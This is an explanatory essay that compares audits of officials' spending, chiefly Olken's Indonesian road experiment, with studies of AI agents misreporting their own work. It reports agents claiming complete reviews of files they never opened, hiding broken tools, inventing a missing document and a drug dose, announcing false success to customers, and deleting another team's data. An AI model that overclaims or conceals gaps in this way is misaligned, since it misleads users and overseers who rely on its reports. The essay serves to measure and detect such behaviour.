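# Checking AI agents' reports of their own work: what audit experiments against corruption show

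## Self-reported work and how an audit is meant to keep it honest

People who delegate work usually learn how it went from the account of whoever did it. An audit checks that account against the work itself. Governments have long needed such checks on officials who look after roads, schools and inspections, and people now need them for AI systems that carry out long tasks alone and then describe what they did.

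In 2003 and 2004, village committees in Java received government grants to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel. Each committee bought the materials, hired the labour and filed accounts. Olken (2007) reports in *Monitoring Corruption* that engineers who dug into the finished roads found less material than the committees had billed for. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to review folders of files and write up the result. In many of the write-ups, the agent claimed a complete review although it had never opened some of the files.

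The committee's accounts and the agent's write-up are both work reports: accounts of a task by whoever carried it out.

### What the person who delegates can see

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model receives a task, and at each step it produces text or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as opening a file, searching a folder or running code. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads at its next step. The loop ends when the model writes a final message with no tool call. The transcript records all the messages, tool calls and results in order.

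In its guidance on testing agents, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript, which records what the agent did, from the outcome, which is the state of things once the agent has stopped. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked even if the database contains no reservation. An auditor can therefore check an agent's report against both the transcript and the outcome.

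Agents also delegate work to subagents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as an isolated instance of the model with its own context, which takes a piece of the task and returns only the result. According to Anthropic's documentation, the subagent's tool calls and their results stay inside it, and the parent agent receives a summary. The parent then relies on a report of the work, much as the human does, and the human may be reading a report of a report. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that one of its models, Opus 5, can pass a subagent's claims on to users without verifying them.

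All of this can be inspected, but people have limited attention for it. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a dashboard, on by default, with the inputs and outputs of every step. One of the tasks that Smyth and colleagues set was to turn 519 documents from a software team into a one-page planning brief. Anyone who followed every tool call would have had to redo much of the reading, which is the work people delegate to avoid. The Javanese roads were similar. Anyone could look at them, but finding out how deep the sand was under the surface took time and digging.

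### Phantom reports, inflated reports and honest mistakes

A phantom report describes work that nobody did. *14.770* (Olken's lecture slides for an MIT course) mentions an Indian public works programme in which officials put invented people on the employment rolls. An inflated report overstates the amount, quality or completeness of real work. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) gives as typical cases a bill for 1,000 cubic metres of rock when 800 arrived, and a road 15 centimetres thick when the accounts claim enough material for 20.

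Whether a claim is phantom or inflated depends on the unit. A claim to have read one particular unopened file is phantom, while the report on the whole review, which did cover ninety other files, is inflated. The distinction is still useful because phantom work is easier to catch. A single visit is enough to discover that a road does not exist, but not that it is five centimetres too thin. In Olken's control villages, the discrepancy was almost entirely in quantities rather than prices, probably because anyone can ask a supplier what gravel costs.

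A report can be false without being dishonest, because sand blows off trucks and an unskilled builder can waste rock without stealing any. Olken had to consider this because villages that expected an audit might have picked better builders. Skill should affect the inexpensive features of a road, such as how compact the surface is and what shape the rocks are, as much as the expensive ones, while theft mainly affects the volume of material. When Olken took the inexpensive features into account, the estimated effect of the audits did not change, which suggests that the audits reduced stealing and did not merely improve the building.

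Intent is even harder to establish with AI agents, and Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent or to what the model "knew". An agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action, or a level of completion, that evidence in its own context contradicts, even if the work it delivers is correct. If an agent opens sixty files out of a hundred and says so, Smyth and colleagues call this an admission. If it doesn't mention the gap, they call this an omission, which they count as misleading but not as an overclaim. In their tests, agents misled the reader by overclaiming or by omission in about four out of five incomplete reviews. Overclaiming differs from hallucination, the usual word for false statements by language models. A hallucination conflicts with the input or the facts of the world, while an overclaim conflicts with the agent's own tool records, which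 are already in its context when it writes the report.

Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single mathematical proof with a planted flaw and asked for a sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form without flagging the change, and claimed to have checked the proof line by line. Missing the flaw is an error, but the claim about checking is harder to classify, because a transcript can show that a file's contents reached the model but not how carefully the model went through them.

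### When honesty pays

The standard economic account of truthful reporting treats it as a choice under risk. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. It treats offenders as having the same basic motives as everyone else but facing different costs and benefits. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) applies the idea to police, auditors and other enforcers, who can take bribes.

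For work reports, the account needs four quantities. The audit probability, *p*, is the chance that someone checks a given piece of work. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that a check finds a false report when there is one. *G* is what the reporter gains from a false report compared with an honest one, including any effort saved by not doing the work. *L* is what the reporter loses if caught, in addition to the gain itself.

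A false report escapes with probability 1 − *pd* and then brings *G*. With probability *pd* an auditor catches it, the gain disappears and the reporter loses *L*. On average, then, a false report is worth (1 − *pd*)*G* − *pdL*, while an honest report is worth zero on the same scale. Honesty pays when that average is zero or less, which rearranges to

*p* × *d* × (*G* + *L*) ≥ *G*.

With a gain of 1, a loss of 4 and a detection rate of one half, the condition becomes *p* × 0.5 × 5 ≥ 1, so auditors must check at least 40 percent of the work. If the loss is only 1, the condition becomes *p* × 0.5 × 2 ≥ 1, and checking all of the work just meets it. The table gives the required audit probability for other values, always with a gain of 1.

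| Loss if caught | Detection rate 0.2 | Detection rate 0.5 | Detection rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 19 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

One cell reads "impossible" because *p* cannot exceed 1. If the detection rate is below *G*/(*G* + *L*), honesty will not be the better choice, however often the auditor visits.

Becker and Stigler's own version, as Olken's slides set it out, concerns an official with wage *w* who could earn *v* elsewhere and who can take a bribe *b*. If caught, the official loses both the job and the bribe. The official is indifferent when *w* − *v* = *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* stands for the whole chance of detection. Put *G* for the bribe, *L* for the wage premium *w* − *v*, and *pd* for the chance of detection, and this is the condition above with an equals sign. It also makes plain where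 the loss comes from. Dismissal from a job that pays no better than the next one costs the official nothing. (In Becker's essay the offender keeps the gain and pays a penalty *f*, so *f* corresponds to *G* + *L*.)

Becker concluded from this sort of arithmetic that, if offenders care only about average outcomes, a low probability of a severe penalty deters as well as a high probability of a mild one, and costs less because police and courts are expensive. Taken literally, this implies checking almost nothing and punishing very severely, but Becker thought the matter was more complicated. People with judicial experience commonly hold that raising the chance of punishment deters more than raising the penalty. If they are right, offenders in Becker's model prefer risk, and very rare checks are no longer the best policy. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the penalty is extreme.

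In any audit, *L* has to be the average loss that follows after an auditor finds something, regardless of the penalty in the rules. Olken's auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as missing receipts, which would hardly support a prosecution.

Olken and Pande also account for people's reluctance to be dishonest, which is stronger in some than in others. Many officials will therefore report honestly even where the inequality fails, and those with few scruples will be the most attracted to posts where cheating is profitable. The chance of detection may also depend on how many others cheat. Olken's slides give a case where it falls one for one as the share of corrupt officials rises. The same wages and penalties can then sustain either a mostly honest service or a mostly corrupt one, and a temporary crackdown can have permanent effects.

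Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, write nearly the same inequality for AI agents. In their simulation, a trader agent seeks approval from a risk-manager agent, which audits some of the trader's claims. They combine *p* and *d* into a single probability and add a term for any difference in effort between composing a false account and an honest one. The algebra carries over to AI agents, but the researchers set the gains and losses in the simulation themselves, and it is much less clear what an agent working on somebody's code stands to lose.

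### Four ways an audit can work

Unlike an audit's other effects, deterrence acts before any auditor arrives, because people expect a visit. Olken's evidence points to deterrence, since spending gaps fell about as much in villages that the auditors had not yet reached when the engineers took their measurements as in villages already audited.

An audit can also correct the work. The auditor finds a thin stretch of road and the committee lays more gravel, or a reviewer sees that an agent skipped forty files and has it read them. Correction works even if the reporter fears no penalty, but it reaches only the work that someone checks. With an audit probability of 0.1 and a detection rate of 0.5, an audit corrects the work behind one false report in twenty. According to the table above, adding a loss of 19 for being caught would be just enough to make honesty worthwhile on every report.

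Audits also give the overseer useful information, even when they don't show whether a particular report is false. A ministry that knows a third of the reported gravel is missing can budget accordingly, and someone who knows how often an agent's reports are wrong can decide which tasks to give it.

Finally, an audit can lead to the removal of bad performers, through dismissal, a lost contract or an election. Olken and Pande describe a study by Ferraz and Finan, which found that among Brazilian mayors with the same number of recorded violations, those audited before an election were less likely to keep office than those audited after it. Voters had to learn of the findings before they could act on them. Removal matters more if corrupt posts attract people with few scruples, because a stiffer penalty alone leaves the same people in place.

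### Why test an audit with a lottery

If a ministry sends auditors to the districts it distrusts, the audited districts will show more theft than the others, which can make audits look harmful. If the auditors go where officials welcome them, audits can look more effective than they are. Comparing the same districts before and after an audit is not much more reliable, because prices, budgets and governments change in the meantime.

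A randomised field experiment avoids this by choosing at random which real villages, firms or offices face the audit. With enough of them, the audited and unaudited groups will be alike on average in everything else, including features nobody recorded. If a later gap between the groups is too large to be chance, it is the effect of the audit. The audits must not influence the unaudited group, however. Village officials talk to their neighbours, so a committee with no audit coming might behave as though it had one. To prevent this, Olken randomised whole subdistricts.

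The experimenter must also know how much false reporting there is in each group, which the audit's own findings measure poorly. Olken and Pande warn that audit data reflect both how much corruption there is and how badly it is hidden. An official who learns to keep tidy receipts or bribes the auditor will pass more audits while stealing as much as before. A more thorough auditor can make corruption look worse while theft is falling.

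Olken therefore measured the outcome separately from the audits. Independent engineers surveyed the roads in both audited and unaudited villages. The villagers didn't know about this survey until the surveyors arrived, and the government's auditors never saw its results. The outcome was missing expenditures, the difference between what a project reported spending and what the engineers estimated it had cost. Telling villages that they would certainly be audited reduced missing expenditures by about eight percentage points.

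For AI agents, an auditor can often use the transcript to do the engineers' job at far lower cost. Smyth and colleagues used only the tool results to list which files had reached the model, so the agent's account did not influence the list. A judge model, which is a second AI model that assesses another's work, then compared the list with the finished report.

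## How often AI agents report work they did not do

Smyth and colleagues made this comparison for 1,140 reviews in a set of tests they call OverclaimBench, which has five review jobs. Three concern code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a check of an infrastructure configuration (100 files) and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). The fourth is to vet 240 files of mathematical proofs, and the fifth is to write the planning brief from 519 documents. Every job ends in a one-page brief, and the prompt asks the agent to state how it scoped its review.

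An agent could have finished any of these jobs. The tools worked and no files were missing. Even the proofs, the longest collection, filled only 76 percent of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models. Nothing in the prompts pushed the agents to lie, and they had no goal to protect, no misdeed to conceal and no user opinion to agree with.

### What counts as reading a file

Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched once a tool result contains at least one line that appears in no other file in the collection. A keyword search that returns one such line is enough, but a folder listing that shows only the filename is not. Lines that a subagent read also count. This rule is generous to the agents. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8 percent had read less than half of the lines.

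When a run does not touch every file, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, classifies its report as an admission, an omission or an explicit overclaim. Claude Opus 5 made an admission in one of the proof reviews. It opened 87 of the 240 files, said that it had read 74 of them line by line, and named the largest group of unread proofs as the main gap. GPT-5.6-terra's report on the payments service was an omission, because it truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not say that it had never opened 85 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 made an explicit overclaim when it opened a single proof and claimed to have read all 240 in full.

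The researchers collected eight verdicts on every incomplete run to see how stable the sorting was. All eight were the same for 91 percent of the runs. Most disagreements were over whether a report was an omission or an overclaim, and these don't affect the total number of misleading reports, which includes both.

### Twelve models on work they could have finished

The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line programs, and the four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each job twenty times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code jobs.

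In 67.9 percent of all 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap. Its report was therefore misleading in 80.4 percent of incomplete runs, or 54.6 percent of all runs. The table gives the results by model, in percent.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Omitted the gap | Explicitly overclaimed | Misleading, as a share of incomplete reviews |
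|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two jobs) | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 | 85 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65 |
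| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82 |
| All models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 | 80 |

The models misled readers in different ways. Grok-4.6 seldom falsely claimed a complete review, but in more than half of its runs its report did not mention the files it had skipped. When Claude Opus 5 left a gap, its report always either disclosed the gap or denied it. A buyer who compared only explicit false claims would rate Grok-4.6 far above the rest, although its incomplete reviews misled readers about as often as those of Claude Fable 5.

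These rates were measured on long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work. They also refined the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Missed defects and the effect of subagents

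To test whether agents that falsely claim a complete review miss important problems, the researchers planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that made the false claim missed 58.2 percent of the defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4 percent. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 claimed to have read all of the roughly 100 files but had not opened 22 of them, including the one containing the disabled alarm.

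Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects than those that made false claims, 76.8 percent, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. A false claim therefore does not predict the worst reviews. Finding a defect depends on whether the agent read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2 percent of defects when all of those lines had reached them and 1.8 percent when they had not. Overclaims are harmful because they give the user no reason to check again.

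One possible remedy is to have the agent divide the reading among subagents. In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half the runs and forbade them in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9 to 97.3 percent, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9 to 69.6 percent. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading also rose, from 80.7 to 93.8 percent.

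The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage without improving honesty. This is true of incomplete reviews, but far fewer reviews were incomplete when subagents did some of the reading (195 out of 600, against 342 without them). Overall, that works out to 276 misleading reports out of 600 without subagents and 183 with them, so a user who requires subagents should expect fewer misleading reports. The incomplete reviews in the two groups may also differ in kind. A parent agent that receives only summaries may not notice that a subagent skipped two files, whereas an agent working alone has the full record of what it read.

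### When the task is impossible

Agents also give false reports when they cannot honestly succeed. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) set 200 tasks that an agent could not complete as asked, because a tool was broken, a file did not contain the answer or a document did not exist. An honest agent would have reported the problem. The users' instructions again did not encourage lying, although the researchers had deliberately created the obstacles.

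When their file-reading tool was broken, agents gave an answer without reporting the failure in 62.5 percent of tasks, averaged over eleven models. The rate ranged from 27.5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 percent for Kimi-K2. When the file opened but lacked the information, agents answered without reporting the problem in an average of 76.4 percent of tasks. In a third group of tasks, the requested file was unreadable, but a readable file with a similar name was in the same folder. Agents answered from the wrong file without saying so 53.6 percent of the time.

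The clearest phantom reports came from tasks that asked the agent to download and analyse a document that did not exist. In 45 percent of these tasks, the agent wrote the document itself, saved it under the requested name and gave no hint that it was invented. Some logs explicitly record the failure. One agent searched for a dose of the blood thinner Xarelto, logged that it had found none, and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

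Small changes to the set-up had large effects. Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When that requirement was removed, the share of tasks in which DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus concealed its failure fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent. An instruction not to guess and to report any problem lowered its rate from 63.8 to 25 percent, and Kimi-K2's from 83.3 to 50 percent. In the 2026 conference version, Guo and colleagues also tried a dedicated tool for reporting failure. Concealment fell from 92.5 to 25 percent when the reading tool was broken, but only from 90 to 67.5 percent when the file lacked the answer. The reporting tool seems to help most when the failure is obvious, since deciding that a file doesn't answer the question takes some judgement.

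These were 2025 models, and one of them, GPT-5, already showed uneven progress. OpenAI had trained it to deceive less, and it never concealed that a document did not exist, but it hid that its reading tool was broken in 62.5 percent of tasks, the same as the average across models.

### False success in ordinary failures

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined failures that nobody had set up on purpose. It compared the agent's closing message with the state of the database in 9,876 existing test conversations with simulated customers. The agent failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those it told the customer that it had done the job, for instance that a refund was on its way. Advani calls this false success. It accounted for 35.6 percent of the failures and 6.2 percent of all conversations. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13 percent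 for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to conclude in its written reasoning that an action must have worked, without checking.

False success made up 45 percent of failures in the airline conversations and 48 percent in retail, but 3 percent in telecom support. In the telecom tests, the simulated customer could also inspect and change the device's state, so someone other than the agent could see whether the fix had worked. This independent check may explain the lower share, but Advani offers that as a hypothesis because only one setting had such a check and it differed from the others in other ways.

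In a second set of tests, AppWorld, coding agents had to enter "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. Agents entered "success" in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs counted. The count excludes runs that stopped without an entry and two agent designs that always entered "success". These tests used much older models, GPT-4o and its contemporaries.

### Reports from real coding sessions

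Laboratory tasks cannot show how often agents make false reports in ordinary use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 that developers had made public. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In 22.58 percent of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early.

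That comes to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18 sessions in 100 contained one. The true number of false reports is probably higher, because developers don't object to false reports they believe. Inaccurate self-reporting also grew as a share of all the episodes from February 2025 onwards, while the overall rate of trouble per user message fell. Part of that growth may have come from command-line sessions becoming more common. Developers tend to delegate larger pieces of work in these sessions, which had a higher share of inaccurate self-reports than sessions inside a code editor. The rise was not statistically significant within either kind of session.

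Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, measured how common the problem is from a random sample of sessions rather than from developers' complaints. They drew 500 sessions from SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues had used, and took one report from each session that had one. After they removed texts that were not clearly accounts of work, 435 reports remained. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the session's record up to that point, and another checked the result. A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it asserted more than the record could support, but not merely because a test was missing.

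By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports, or 37.24 percent, contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those 162 contained two or more. The researchers did not count claims they could not settle as unfaithful, so the true share may be higher.

#### What the false claims are about

Yang and colleagues classified a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims fit more than one category.

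| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent announces that work is complete when a required part is missing |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending to-do items when its own folder listing shows 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presents a guess about a fault as its established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent calls a new release healthy on the strength of a check on the old one |

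All these claims came from cases where a user had noticed something wrong, so the shares may be too low for kinds of error that are hard to notice.

In one case of overstated success, an agent had to resolve conflicts between a pull request, which is a proposal to add changes to a shared codebase, and other changes. It merged the two sets of changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But the agent had uploaded its work to a new branch in the main project, while the pull request drew on a branch in the contributor's own copy. The user checked the pull request and saw that the conflicts were still there. The agent tried another branch name, which changed nothing, before it worked out that it had been using the wrong copy of the project. It then uploaded the work again and checked that the pull request had no conflicts.

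Nearly everything behind that report was real, including the merge, the tests and the upload. The report was still inflated, and a reviewer who looked only for evidence of effort, or only at the test results, would have passed it.

#### What a false report costs

After a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, which excludes the time users spent reading and thinking. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases pull the averages up. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 percent of their messages in these cases, against 17.90 percent in a random sample from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction will have been with the broken software rather than the report about it, and the comparison does not separate the two. The figures also exclude false reports that nobody caught,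 which may have done more harm.

### How well an automatic check works

Yang and colleagues also built a checker called FaithDetector that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It takes a report and the record of the work before it, picks out the claims it can check, and compares each with the record, using the four categories as a guide. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

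The most important measures for anyone who wants to use such a checker are precision, the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, and recall, the share of unfaithful claims that the checker flags. FaithDetector had a precision of 90.93 percent and a recall of 86.98 percent, while the simple request had a precision of 78.75 percent and a recall of 59.71 percent. Recall is the closest measure here to the detection rate *d*, though it is based on individual claims rather than whole reports.

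The researchers' main result is a macro-F1 of 93.06 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for unfaithful claims (88.91 percent) with the F1 for faithful ones (97.21 percent). Because faithful claims are easier to classify, the average somewhat overstates how well the checker detects unfaithful ones. It misses about one unfaithful claim in eight.

One agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, but the simple request did not. In another case, FaithDetector raised a false alarm. The agent said that an installation command had created a certain file. Human annotators accepted this because the file had not existed before and the command had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody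 had looked at the file afterwards.

Advani got much worse results from judge models. Five of them read the customer-service conversations and decided whether the agent had completed the task. The best judge had a 64 percent chance of rating a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help, and they appeared to take confident closing language as a sign of success. If a company reviewed only the tenth of conversations that the best judge found most suspect, it would catch 13 percent of the false successes. With a simple statistical classifier based on the words in the conversation, it would catch 72 percent, although half of the classifier's alarms would be false. The classifier did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail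 ones, or vice versa.

Several differences could explain the gap between these judges and FaithDetector. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they gave a single verdict on a whole conversation, whereas FaithDetector goes through the record claim by claim. The two tests also used different material. I would interpret "an AI checked it" very differently depending on whether the AI gave one overall verdict or checked each claim.

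### Why the rates differ so much

The main results, side by side, look hard to reconcile.

| Source | What counts as false | Out of what | Rate | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Claiming full coverage or hiding a gap | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% | Claude 5, GPT-5.6 and contemporaries |
| Guo and colleagues | Not disclosing a broken reading tool | Tasks with that fault | 62.5% | GPT-5, Claude 4 and older |
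| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports | 37.2% | Agents in use in early 2026, mostly Claude |
| Advani | Telling a customer that a failed task succeeded | Failed conversations | 35.6% | GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 and contemporaries |
| Tang and colleagues | A misreport that a developer objected to | All episodes of objection | 22.6% | Agents from 2024 to early 2026, mostly unidentified |

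Much of the difference between the rates comes from what each is a share of, shown in the third column. Three of the five are shares of work that had already gone wrong. Including successful work lowers them, from 80.4 to 54.6 percent for the file reviews and from 35.6 to 6.2 percent for customer service. The rate from Yang and colleagues comes closest to measuring how often a report on ordinary work contains something false, which is what a developer would want to know. It comes from public projects whose developers had volunteered their logs, so the rate may be different for private company work.

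How often this happens also depends on the type of task. An agent reviewing files has hundreds of chances to skip something, and the user can't tell from the brief that it did. A customer-service task usually requires only one or two changes to a database.

The rates also depend on the threshold for calling something false. Another group of researchers also searched SWE-chat for agents that oversold their work, but reported severe cases separately. In these, the misrepresentation was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. They found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of sessions, about a twentieth of the 37.2 percent that Yang and colleagues found in reports from the same collection. The two figures are compatible because the higher one includes errors as small as a wrong count of to-do items, which are far too minor to count as severe. Someone deciding how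 many reports to check can use the higher figure to estimate how often a check would find any problem, and the lower one to estimate how often it would find a severe one.

Model generation may explain some of the remaining difference, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show a trend. None of them measured false reports by the models that OpenAI and Google released in November 2026. The latest comparison that includes those models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often each of 20 models cheats as an agent on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and that Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash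 reached 62.8 percent.

These rates measure cheating, which is different from false reporting. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In an example from Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The deletion would have counted as cheating even if the agent had reported it. However, an agent that reads sixty of a hundred files and claims to have read them all may not break any of the task's rules, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent rate doesn't show how trustworthy its reports are.

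## Certain audits: village roads in Indonesia

Olken's experiment with village road committees in Java tested how much a check would change work reports, which the rate of false reports alone does not show. Some committees knew before they bought any gravel that government auditors would come, while the others had little reason to expect a visit.

The money for the roads came from the Kecamatan Development Project, an Indonesian government programme financed by a World Bank loan. (A *kecamatan* is a subdistrict, here typically 10 to 20 villages.) A typical village received about $8,800, more than its government usually spent in a year, and elected a committee to build the road without a contractor. The committee received the money in three instalments. Before it could draw the second and third, it had to explain its spending at an open village meeting, but usually only 30 to 50 people attended,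 most of them from the village elite.

A dishonest committee had two main ways to take money. It could have a supplier write a receipt for more rock than arrived, and share the extra money with the supplier. It could also use unpaid volunteers, who are common on public works in Java, and bill the project for wages it never paid. BPKP, the government's development audit agency, already inspected some of these projects, but each village had only about a 4 percent chance of a visit.

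### From the announcement to the last audit

A computer drew lots among the subdistricts, so either all the study villages in a subdistrict expected audits or none did. Of the 608 villages, 283 were in the audit group and 325 in the control group. (Within both groups, a separate lottery gave some villages extra invitations to the accountability meetings, with or without anonymous comment forms.)

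At the meeting where the audit villages began to plan construction, a fieldworker announced that BPKP would certainly audit the project, either during construction or afterwards. The auditors would inspect both the accounts and the road, then present their results to a special village meeting. When the audit was announced, the design and budget were already final, so the committee could not adapt them to it, but nobody had started to buy materials or build. About two months later, BPKP sent the committee a letter confirming the audit and explaining in more detail what it would cover.

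In January and early February 2004, while construction was under way, auditors spent two days in one randomly chosen village in each audit subdistrict. They presented their findings to a public meeting, where the committee could propose corrections. These early visits were mainly meant to show that the threat of an audit was real. BPKP then wrote to all the audit villages again to say it would visit once the roads were finished, and it made those visits in September.

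A committee that had misused money risked its neighbours' anger and the loss of future grants. Village officials could be prosecuted but rarely were. More often, those who had stolen money had to return it in public, which could be very humiliating.

Olken's engineers made their unannounced survey of the roads between May and August, after construction but before the final audits.

### Estimating what a road really cost

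Olken defined missing expenditures as

log(reported spending) − log(estimated actual spending).

For small gaps, the log difference is close to a percentage, but for larger gaps it is less exact. The average gap for roads in the control villages is 0.277, which means that reported spending is about 32 percent above the estimate and about 24 percent of the reported money is missing. The rest of this section treats the log difference as a percentage, as Olken does.

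The reported figure came from each committee's final accounts. To estimate the actual figure, the engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points on the road and measured the sand, rock and gravel in them. They multiplied these amounts by the road's length and average width to estimate the total quantity of each material. Surveyors collected three to five price quotes for each material and took the median. They used only sources outside the village, in case its suppliers were colluding with the committee, and did not mention the road programme until the end of the interview.

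Labour was harder to reconstruct because it left nothing in the road to dig up and measure. Workers told the surveyors which tasks were paid, what the daily wage was and how long they had worked. Olken combined their answers with the engineers' measurements of how much had been built and an assumption about how much one person can do in a day.

Honest builders also lose some material, and engineers who dig into a road to measure it will miss some more. To measure these losses, Olken's team built four 60-metre test roads in different parts of the study area. They measured the materials in the delivery trucks. Between a week and a year after each road was finished, engineers dug it up with the same methods they used in the villages. For every cubic metre of rock they found, 1.2 cubic metres had gone in. The ratio was 1.75 for gravel and exactly 1 for sand. Some of the gravel had probably slipped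 between the rocks and been counted as sand. Treating sand and gravel as one material lowers the average missing expenditures across all the villages from 24 to 22 percent but does not otherwise change the results.

Olken also used the test roads to set a standard for how fast labourers work. Depending on the task, the workers were 50 to 700 percent faster than the speeds in the programme's official planning figures, which apparently dated from the 1970s. He reduced the measured speeds by 20 percent to allow for breaks and because people probably work faster when watched.

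Any error in these calibrations affects the estimated level of theft much more than the estimated effect of the audits. Suppose that the engineers recover only 1/*k* of some material. This adds log *k* to the gap for that material in every village, audited or not, so it cancels when we subtract one group's gap from the other's. Olken therefore advises caution about the estimated levels.

In about 12 percent of villages, the engineers' data could not be matched to the accounts. For example, some villages had covered the road with asphalt and refused to let anyone break it. These gaps in the data were unrelated to whether the village expected an audit.

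### How much less money went missing

The table shows missing expenditures in percent. The second row adds smaller works built along with the road, such as culverts and retaining walls. The differences are adjusted for the invitations and comment forms, so they do not always equal one column minus the other.

| Spending covered | Control villages | Audit villages | Difference | Standard error | p-value |
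|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 27.7 | 19.2 | −8.5 | 4.4 | 0.058 |
| Road and smaller works | 29.1 | 19.9 | −9.1 | 4.3 | 0.034 |
| Road materials only | 24.0 | 16.2 | −7.8 | 5.3 | 0.143 |
| Unskilled road labour only | 31.2 | 23.1 | −7.7 | 10.8 | 0.477 |

If the audits had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 6 out of 100 such experiments (p = 0.058). The 95 percent confidence interval for the road runs from a fall of about 17 points to roughly no change. With the smaller works included, it runs from a fall of about 17.5 points to a fall of less than one. Materials and labour seem to have improved by similar amounts, but neither result is statistically significant on its own.

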